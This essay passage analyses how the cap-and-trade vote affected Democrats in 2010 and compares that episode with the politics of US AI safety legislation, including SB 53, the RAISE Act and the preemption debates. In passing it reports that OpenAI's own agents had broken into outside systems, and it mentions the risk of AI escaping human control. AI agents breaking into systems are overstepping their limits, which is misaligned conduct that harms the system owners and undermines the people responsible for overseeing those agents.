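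Within a week of the 2010 election, the political scientists Eric McGhee and John Sides estimated in *Which Roll Call Votes Hurt the Democrats?* (The Monkey Cage, 2010) that voting for cap-and-trade lost a Democratic incumbent 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 for the stimulus and 4.5 for health care. Supporting the bank bailout carried no measurable penalty, perhaps because a Republican president had proposed it. The cap-and-trade penalty was larger in more Republican districts, reaching 5.7 points for Ike Skelton of Missouri.

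Others found no effect. In *The most damaging roll call vote* (Enik Rising, 2010), Seth Masket reported on a study he did with Steven Greene of 41 Democrats seeking reelection in the party's most conservative districts. Those who had voted for the health care bill did 5.2 points worse, but the climate vote made no statistically significant difference. With only 41 members, though, they could easily have missed a penalty of 2 points. Josh Rosenau (Grist, 2010) analyzed contested races across the House and found that the climate vote explained nothing more once he had accounted for the health care vote.

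An average near zero can also combine a penalty in some districts with a benefit in others. Michael Levi found signs of both in *Cap-and-Trade Didn't Kill the Dems*. Across 334 races, the climate vote by itself predicted almost nothing. But among 122 Democrats in competitive or Republican-leaning districts, those who supported the bill lost half a point for every point by which their district favored Republican presidential candidates. In a district that favored Republicans by 10 points, a supporter lost 5 points, give or take 4. In Democratic-leaning districts, a yes vote may have helped.

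Levi measured the margin between the candidates, while the other researchers measured the Democrat's share of the vote. A candidate who falls from 50 percent to 47.5 percent loses 5 points of margin, so Levi's estimate for that district equals about 2.5 points of vote share, close to McGhee and Sides's average.

The two academic papers put more weight on health care. Brady, Fiorina and Wilkins (2011) asked in *The 2010 Elections* why political scientists had failed to forecast the size of the Democratic defeat. Brady and Fiorina also presented the analysis with Douglas Rivers in the Hoover Institution article. The analysis adjusted for each member's share of the vote in 2008, Obama's share in the district, and whether the member had first won the seat in 2006 or 2008. The researchers let the effect of each roll-call vote vary with Obama's support, tried four statistical methods, and reported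 the results most and least favorable to their hypothesis.

In the more favorable set, voting for health care lost a Democrat 9 points where Obama had won 45 percent of the vote, 7 points where he had won half, and less than 4 where he had won 60 percent. The cap-and-trade penalties were smaller, and where Obama had won 60 percent a yes vote helped. If every Democrat had voted no on both bills, the party would have kept between 22 and 40 more seats. Democrats finished with 193 seats, 25 short of a majority, so at the low estimate they would still have lost control of the House. The article does not divide these seats between the two votes.

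*One Vote Out of Step?* (Nyhan, McGhee and colleagues, 2012) tried to make the members more comparable by matching yes voters with no voters from similar districts. It refines earlier work by McGhee, Sides, Masket and Greene, who were all co-authors, so it is not an independent check. The estimated penalty for health care was 5.8 points, according to Nyhan's *The effects of health care reform in 2010 and beyond*. In simulations where Democrats in competitive districts voted against health care, the party kept an average of 25 more seats and had a 62 percent chance of holding the House.

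The paper also used surveys of more than 28,000 voters in about 230 districts, as The Journalist's Resource reports. Voters saw members who supported health care reform as more liberal and further from their own views, even after the researchers accounted for the members' overall voting records. Supporting cap-and-trade did not have this effect. In The Monkey Cage (2012), Sides wrote that a vote for it was associated with a 3-point penalty in district results, but that among individual voters its only effect was to make Democrats more supportive of their representative. If the climate vote caused the 3-point penalty, the surveys should probably have shown some voters other than Democrats turning against members over it. The district figure may therefore partly reflect some other difference between members who voted for the bill and those who voted against it.

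| Researchers | Health care penalty | Cap-and-trade penalty |
|---|---|---|
| McGhee and Sides, The Monkey Cage | 4.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Masket and Greene, Enik Rising | 5.2 points | Not significant |
| Levi, converted to vote share | 3.7 points | 2.5 points where the district leaned Republican by 10 |
| Brady and colleagues, where Obama won half the vote | About 7 points | Smaller |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 5.8 points | About 3 points in district results |

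### Why the two votes are hard to separate

Most Democrats voted the same way on the climate and health care bills. If a member who supported both finished 8 points below expectations, the result does not show which vote was responsible. Only members who split their votes can help separate the two effects, and the Hoover count includes 16 of them among its 38 incumbents in districts McCain carried. These members were unusual, however. One who supported the climate bill but not health care, for example, might have had a strong personal following or an unusual local economy.

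Both votes may also be proxies for party loyalty. Levi thought that in Republican districts, supporting Waxman-Markey was part of what it meant to be a Democrat. McGhee and Sides acknowledged that their estimates might reflect loyalty to the party rather than the effect of particular bills.

These studies all compare members who voted yes with members who voted no, so they cannot detect electoral damage that both groups suffered. Earl Pomeroy of North Dakota voted against Waxman-Markey but believes the bill contributed to his defeat. He told Cama and Sobczyk (2021), in *Moderates love Dems’ climate agenda. What changed from 2009?*, that the public took the vote to mean Democrats "didn't understand what's going on with jobs." If he is right, the bill hurt Democrats who opposed it, and the estimates are too low. But Pomeroy had voted for the health care bill, which explains his loss at least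 as well.

Another problem with the estimates of lost seats is that if a given vote had not happened, Republicans would have campaigned on something else. The journalist Jonathan Chait and the political scientist Kevin Collins argued that without the health care law, another bill would have become the symbol of liberal excess, and Chait named cap-and-trade as a candidate. Sides replied that it is harder to frighten voters with a bill that never became law. Cap-and-trade never did, which may be why the climate vote seems to have hurt Democrats less than the health care vote.

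The best-supported estimate is that voting for the bill reduced House Democrats' vote share by about 2 or 3 points in competitive and Republican-leaning districts, though it is still plausible that it had no effect. The penalty may have been larger in the most conservative districts, and a yes vote may have helped in liberal ones. Daily Kos' *It's Not the Climate Bill, Stupid* (2010) reports a poll, cited by supporters of the bill, in which only 1 percent of people who voted Republican named energy or cap-and-trade as their biggest concern about the Democrat, although 7 percent picked the "energy tax" from a list of six Republican arguments. The poll is compatible with the estimate, because 2 points of the total vote in a close race is about 4 percent of the Republican's voters, which is between those two figures.

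A penalty of that size probably lost Democrats a few seats. Levi estimated that voting no would have given Bob Etheridge of North Carolina a 60 percent chance of winning, Michael McMahon of New York 20 percent, and Tom Perriello of Virginia 10 percent. Those chances add up to about one seat. He also thought four Democrats who won after voting no would probably have lost if they had voted yes. McGhee and Sides's larger estimates for conservative districts would imply more losses, but there is little evidence that the climate vote alone lost them anything close to 25 seats.

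### Rick Boucher and Joe Manchin

Levi's data left out Rick Boucher, who probably lost his seat because of the vote. Boucher, who had won the concessions for coal in the House bill, was unopposed in 2008, so Levi had no earlier contest to compare with 2010. Boucher had represented southwestern Virginia since 1983 and usually won at least 60 percent of the vote, according to the Associated Press (2010). In 2010 he lost to Morgan Griffith, a leading Republican in the state legislature, by 51 percent to 46. Boucher had raised $2.46 million to Griffith's $569,000, according to Ballotpedia's *Rick Boucher*.

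Boucher had voted against the health care law, so that vote can't explain his defeat. Griffith and outside groups accused him of betraying the coal industry. Asked in the Washington Examiner's *Rick Boucher* whether he would have run if Boucher had opposed the climate bill, Griffith said, "I don't know, I might have," but added that the climate vote had made it obvious Boucher no longer represented the district.

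The Washington Examiner's *Losing political bets* reports that Boucher argued he had won major concessions for coal and that the EPA would regulate carbon anyway if Congress did not. This was a reasonable case to put to a utility executive, but it was harder to make to miners than Griffith's simpler argument that Boucher had voted for a limit on carbon. To accept Boucher's case, a miner had to believe that the bill would have been worse without him, that the EPA would act, and that subsidies for carbon capture would keep mines open in the 2020s.

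The district was also turning against Democrats. Wise County, in the coalfields, had voted 63 to 35 for McCain, and two longtime Democratic legislators from the area lost their seats in the November 2009 state elections. Boucher might have faced a hard race in any case. But he lost by only 5 points, so he would have won if about one voter in forty had switched from Griffith to him. His climate vote quite likely moved that many people, especially as he had also negotiated the bill.

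In neighboring West Virginia, the Democratic governor, Joe Manchin, was running for the Senate. In October 2010 he released an advertisement in which he fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill. Reid had already given up on the bill in July, so Manchin was using the advertisement to show coal-state voters that he differed from the Democrats who had voted for it.

Manchin won, but he was already a well-known governor, and his victory does not show how many votes the advertisement brought him. Democrats who opposed the party's agenda could still lose. Glenn Nye of Virginia voted against Waxman-Markey and the health care bill, and Mother Jones' *A Referendum on Climate Action?* reports that he lost by 10 points.

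### What Democrats did afterward

Democrats had blamed an energy vote for lost seats once before, after the 1993 energy tax, and the measured effect was modest then too. Sides cites Gary Jacobson's estimate of a penalty of 1 or 2 points for supporting the 1993 budget, which included the energy tax when it passed the House.

Democrats seem to have lost more votes over health care than over cap-and-trade, but the health care bill became law. Nyhan points out that parties are often willing to accept electoral losses to enact their main policies. House members who voted for Waxman-Markey had taken a risk for a bill that never became law, which probably made the vote look like a worse mistake than it would have from the estimates alone.

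*How Senate Dems broke decadeslong climate losing streak*, an article republished by Sen. Brian Schatz's office, describes how Senate Democrats spent the next twelve years looking for climate policies that could hold their members together. In 2021 Representative Jared Huffman of California told Cama and Sobczyk that the new climate package was different because "no one is being asked to walk the plank." Pomeroy also thought it was safer, since it would not raise energy prices much or hurt manufacturers. Democrats had combined climate and social spending in one bill. Barry Rabe, who studies environmental policy at the University of Michigan, thought this might protect the climate measures from separate attack, but he warned that it could make the whole package unpopular if voters saw one part as wasteful.

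The climate law of 2022 offered $379 billion in incentives and grants and contained few measures that made polluters pay. The main exception was a fee on methane, which Congress combined with more than $1 billion in subsidies for the oil and gas industry. Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, had already removed a $150 billion program to push electric utilities toward clean power.

Democrats chose this design only partly out of fear of another defeat like the one in 2010. They also had to satisfy Manchin, and they were using reconciliation, which does not allow ordinary regulation. But reconciliation does allow taxes, as the methane fee shows, so it does not explain why they chose subsidies over a general price on carbon. The belief that voters had punished the party for cap-and-trade probably helps explain that choice. Republicans still called the clean energy provisions a "gas tax".

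## AI developers that endorse regulation: what the comparison shows

AI safety groups have to decide how far to bargain with the companies they want regulated, a choice much like the one EDF and NRDC made in 2006. The safety groups want laws to keep the most capable AI models from causing disasters, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. The companies that train these models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and some of them say they want such laws too.

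Other writers have looked to climate change for lessons about AI. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* cites the fall in solar panel prices, which were about 400 times as high in 1975 as they are now, as encouraging. *Notes from the other existential risk* recommends preparations that would help whichever forecast proves right. Using USCAP's history to judge bargains over AI bills is the present author's inference.

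### Two California bills

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and tied their liability for a disaster to the quality of those protocols. The original bill would also have created a state agency to issue detailed guidance and allowed the state to act against a developer before any harm occurred.

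Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The legislators dropped the new agency and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own version. It believed the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. It still disliked the rules for auditors and the short deadlines for reporting incidents.

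The other developers were less supportive. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and OpenAI said the federal government should regulate AI, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had also opposed Waxman-Markey, urged Newsom to veto the bill. Some Democrats in Washington acknowledged the amendments but still found "substantial problems" with the bill, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill.

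Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on their report. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. The bill required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers also had to publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

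Legislators weakened SB 53 before its final votes. The table is based on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which attributes the changes to opponents' concerns.

| Provision | Earlier version | Version of 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Dropped |
| Annual revenue at which the full rules apply | $100 million | $500 million |
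| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excluded contractors |
| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Power to adjust which developers the law covers | Attorney General | Legislature, with advice from a state agency |

For the smallest company under the full rules, the maximum penalty for a violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

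Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after these amendments (Anthropic, 2025). KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that it was the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic also asked for provisions the bill lacked, including more detail about developers' safety tests and a way for regulators to update the rules. Legislators had just taken a power similar to the latter from the Attorney General.

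The concessions did not win over the trade associations. The committee still listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, wanted more amendments. The committee noted, however, that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. OpenAI had asked Newsom that summer to let companies satisfy state rules by signing a European code of practice or working with a federal testing center.

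Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply.

SB 53 never faced a close vote in the legislature. Before the September amendments, the state Senate had passed it 37–0 and the Assembly committee had approved an earlier version 10–0. Wiener and the sponsors mainly had to satisfy the governor, who had vetoed their last bill but had already published a report explaining roughly what he would accept. Waxman, by contrast, had to make concessions to dozens of House members.

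### The later state laws

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating the penalties down to $1 million and $3 million.

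By June 2026 OpenAI supported this kind of law, endorsing SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as common frameworks for other states (OpenAI 2026). On 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane 2026). He admitted that OpenAI had not previously supported some of these bills, and said it had changed its position because of a recent jump in what AI models could do.

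Two of the four, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with independent auditing, which had been dropped from SB 53. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for approving organizations that assess AI risks, but it does not require developers to hire them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits the bill covers.

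Newsom signed both bills on the day OpenAI endorsed them, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The legislature had already passed them, so OpenAI gave up little by endorsing them, and the endorsement probably didn't affect whether they became law. It may matter more as a public position that OpenAI would find awkward to abandon.

OpenAI has changed its position before, though. In March 2025, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that the top AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and competition with China. Eighteen months later, OpenAI was asking for mandatory rules again. In the meantime, its own agents had broken into outside systems. That is a better reason to change position than an election, but a safety group planning a two-year campaign cannot assume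 that the new position will last.

On 29 September 2026, twenty days after Lehane wrote that the danger demanded "more than voluntary commitments," OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI could still support a law after signing, but the accord gave members of Congress who oppose a law an alternative to cite.

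### State laws in the role of the EPA

USCAP's companies preferred one federal program to EPA rules or fifty state programs. AI companies now make almost the same argument against separate state laws, and they want preemption, a federal law that overrides them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that large technology firms were increasingly lobbying for preemption by May 2026, and quotes a lawyer who warned that preemption becomes harder as states pass more laws.

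State laws therefore push developers toward Congress, as the EPA once pushed utilities. OpenAI is fairly open about this. Lehane calls its plan "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules and Congress then turns them into a national standard. In its June agenda, OpenAI said it would support preempting state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework was in place.

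State laws are a more secure bargaining tool than the EPA's authority was. The EPA had not yet issued its endangerment finding when the House passed Waxman-Markey, and a later administration revoked the finding, whereas a president cannot revoke a state law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. A year later, the administration still had no statute overriding state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

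Pressure can weaken a state law even without preemption. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker version. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

The filibuster also helps supporters of regulation this time, whereas in 2009 it helped opponents. The country had no national cap on emissions then, so climate groups needed 60 Senate votes to get one and their opponents could wait. AI developers already have to obey state laws, and they need Congress to override them. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) noted that Republicans would need votes from Senate Democrats to pass the preemption plan that Trump proposed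 in March. Under that plan, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development," according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

Republicans had tried to avoid the problem by putting a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a 2025 reconciliation bill. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Murkowski's resolution against the EPA would likewise have taken away regulators' power without putting a federal limit in its place, but it got 47 votes. By the time PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* appeared, preemption had failed twice as an attachment to other bills, and its supporters were hoping to add it to a package on children's online safety.

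### What Congress might trade for preemption

The first serious offer came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but not from regulating how people use them. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors check every six months whether they were following those plans. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. A thirty-day violation could have cost a developer $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

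On audits and penalties, the draft was therefore stricter than the California law it might have displaced. But those requirements would expire after three years, and until then no state could respond to a danger that Congress had overlooked. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator with his own safety bill, later said of the limit on states, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Waxman-Markey had offered a similar exchange when it limited the EPA's authority, but its cap was to last for decades.

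In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Trahan proposed on 19 November to rewrite the clause as "floor preemption," which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

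Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within seven days. Under ordinary preemption, that rule would replace both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline. If the federal rule were only a floor, it would replace California's deadline but leave New York's shorter one in force.

A federal floor protects stricter state laws, but it also removes much of the industry's reason to want a federal law, because a developer selling its models nationwide would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. In 2009, utilities likewise found a cap much less attractive if the EPA could add its own rules on top. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether a floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork it has now, and for developers it largely would.

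The rewritten bill should be a good test of OpenAI's September position. Lehane wrote that the company would support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed." If OpenAI backs a federal minimum that states can exceed, that would show it wants national rules for more than avoiding state ones.

### Companies and donors on both sides

USCAP's oil companies endorsed a cap while belonging to an association that organized rallies against it. The closest parallel in AI is in political donations. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 to support light federal regulation. Its largest donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, who gave about $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a venture capital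 firm, gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

A rival network, Public First, formed months later to support stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

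The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost the primary. OpenAI published its support for the RAISE Act on 3 June, the same month a committee funded by its president helped defeat Bores.

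ConocoPhillips itself paid dues to the American Petroleum Institute, whereas Brockman funded the campaign with his own money, not OpenAI's. Even so, a state legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act would probably focus more on what happened to Bores than on OpenAI's policy agenda.

After the primary, so many OpenAI employees objected that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. Skilled AI researchers can easily find work at a competitor, which gives them a kind of influence over their employer that environmental groups never had over Duke or BP.

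By the end of the midterms, Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates had won. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and at least 41 of its 48 candidates had won, though many were in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general elections.

The donors' other contributions were much larger. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mostly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans gave $50 million. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is also a frontier developer, spent more than $445 million on the election. These totals cover many causes besides AI, so comparing them with Public First's budget would repeat the mistake Nisbet and Romm made with lobbying budgets.

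In 2009 the environmental groups had little money they could legally use against a senator who voted no. AI safety advocates solved the same problem within about a year, but some of their money came from a frontier AI developer.

### Could the safety groups walk away?

Skocpol thought the environmental groups were bound to keep giving ground in USCAP because they had no alternative to a deal. EDF could hardly campaign for a full auction of allowances after signing the Blueprint. The sponsors of SB 53 were freer because they were not in a coalition with Anthropic, and no developer had a veto over what they asked for. After the legislature took audits out of the bill, they could still ask for them. If Anthropic had opposed the final bill, Encode Justice and the other sponsors could have gone on supporting it.

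The Public First network is less independent, because Anthropic's money supports part of it. It is also the closest thing the safety movement has to an organization that can reward or punish politicians. If Trahan's bill came to include a rule that Anthropic thought unworkable, Public First would risk losing a major donor by supporting the rule. There is no sign that this has happened, and so far Anthropic has often asked for more than legislators gave it. The condition on its donation also keeps that money out of elections. Still, the network would be safer with more donors who do not build AI.

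Anthropic has commercial reasons to support some rules, too. It wrote that SB 53 "would formalize practices" that it and several competitors already followed. A law like that costs Anthropic little and stops rivals from saving money by doing less, much as a cap would have cost DuPont less than a company that had not yet cut its emissions. Anthropic makes roughly this argument, warning that without the law developers might "dial back" their safety programs to compete. Its interests and the public's coincide here, but they might not if a law required Anthropic to delay a profitable model.

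Other groups have chosen outside pressure. PauseAI organizes protests calling for a halt to developing the most powerful models. Guardrails Alliance, a political committee critical of the industry, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. It has said it will oppose candidates the AI industry supports. EPIC has fought every federal attempt at preemption, mainly to protect privacy and civil rights.

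### Angry voters, few members

AI safety groups can draw on more public concern than the climate groups could. In January 2009 Americans ranked global warming last among 20 priorities. In November 2026 two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. More than half said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers.

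In the summer of 2009, the voters who frightened members of Congress opposed the climate bill, whereas now they support AI regulation. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members would fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they feared pro-AI spending.

But many of these voters are angry about data centers, electricity bills and jobs, which the frontier safety bills don't address. A senator could vote to make data centers pay for their own power, tell constituents that he had stood up to the AI companies, and still oppose mandatory audits. HR NEWS also found shortly before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes, which fits poorly with the exit poll. People asked directly about AI may have overstated how much it mattered to them.

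Skocpol contrasted USCAP with Health Care for America Now, the coalition of unions and community groups that organized in the states for health reform. Nobody has yet built a counterpart for AI safety. Labor and civil society groups supported SB 53, which is a start, but Public First relies on large donations, and the campaigns against data centers are local and have their own aims.

The parties have not fully taken sides on AI, a political advantage that climate policy had lost by 2009. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the resistance to the 2025 ban on state AI laws. Republican-controlled Texas has its own AI law. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state regulation. One of the three chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety is a Republican.

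That could change quickly. Democrats campaigned against the technology industry in 2026 and won, while the industry's largest donors mostly supported Republicans. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the end of November, according to Lau and colleagues. But Democrats will have 56 senators in January, so they will need at least four Republican votes for cloture, and Trump could veto the bill.

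### The case for negotiating

Safety groups that negotiated have gotten laws passed. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, a weaker bill that now binds every large developer operating in California. A state law can reach these companies because they sell the same models everywhere, whereas a carbon cap in California could not have covered a power plant in Ohio.

Negotiation also gave the groups a better ally than USCAP's companies had been. A legislator who hears from a trade association that a safety rule is impossible can ask why Anthropic says it can comply. Frontier developers also warn about their own products in terms that no utility used about coal. Lehane wrote that developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, "unless and until it can be done safely." Such warnings make it harder for opponents to call the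 danger imaginary, because they come from companies that profit from AI.

The early laws may also get stronger with time, as Lloyd Doggett hoped Waxman-Markey would. Legislators dropped audits from SB 53 in 2025, and a year later California was setting up a system to approve and register auditors. The federal draft of June 2026 would have made audits mandatory. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original law, are now on their way to Congress.

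OpenAI's change of position is weaker evidence that negotiating works. It opposed SB 1047 and supported similar but milder laws two years later, so the concessions may have helped. But the company attributes the change to the jump in AI capabilities, and break-ins by its agents gave it an urgent reason to look responsible. Negotiations with safety groups caused neither the jump nor the break-ins.

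### The case against

The negotiated laws mostly require developers to do what they were already doing. Anthropic gave this as a reason to pass SB 53, but a critic could argue that it limits what the law achieves. California will learn more about developers' safety plans, and SB 53 forbids developers to break those plans, but each developer still decides what its plan says. The new auditing laws have not restored the audit requirement that legislators removed, because developers still do not have to hire the auditors that SB 813 would approve.

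The bargain over preemption could do more damage than a weak state law. If safety groups had accepted the June draft and Congress had passed it, states would have lost their power over AI development for three years. By November, after an election, Trahan was offering to let stronger state laws stand, so the groups would have given up state powers that they might be able to keep.

This argument has the same weakness as the case for Boxer's stricter Senate bill in 2009, which is that better terms achieve little without the votes to pass them. The FRONTIER Act is becoming more attractive to safety groups as it becomes less attractive to developers and perhaps to its Republican author. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told the winners after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate."

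Hunt is right about federal law, but the failure of a federal bill would affect AI safety groups differently than it affected environmental groups. When the climate bill failed, environmental groups had to rely on the EPA, whose authority later presidents could weaken. If the FRONTIER Act fails, SB 53 and the RAISE Act will remain law, and other states can go further. Safety groups can therefore refuse a bad federal deal more easily than EDF could in 2009, as long as they think the states can act fast enough. Anyone who doubts this has a stronger reason to accept what Congress will pass now.
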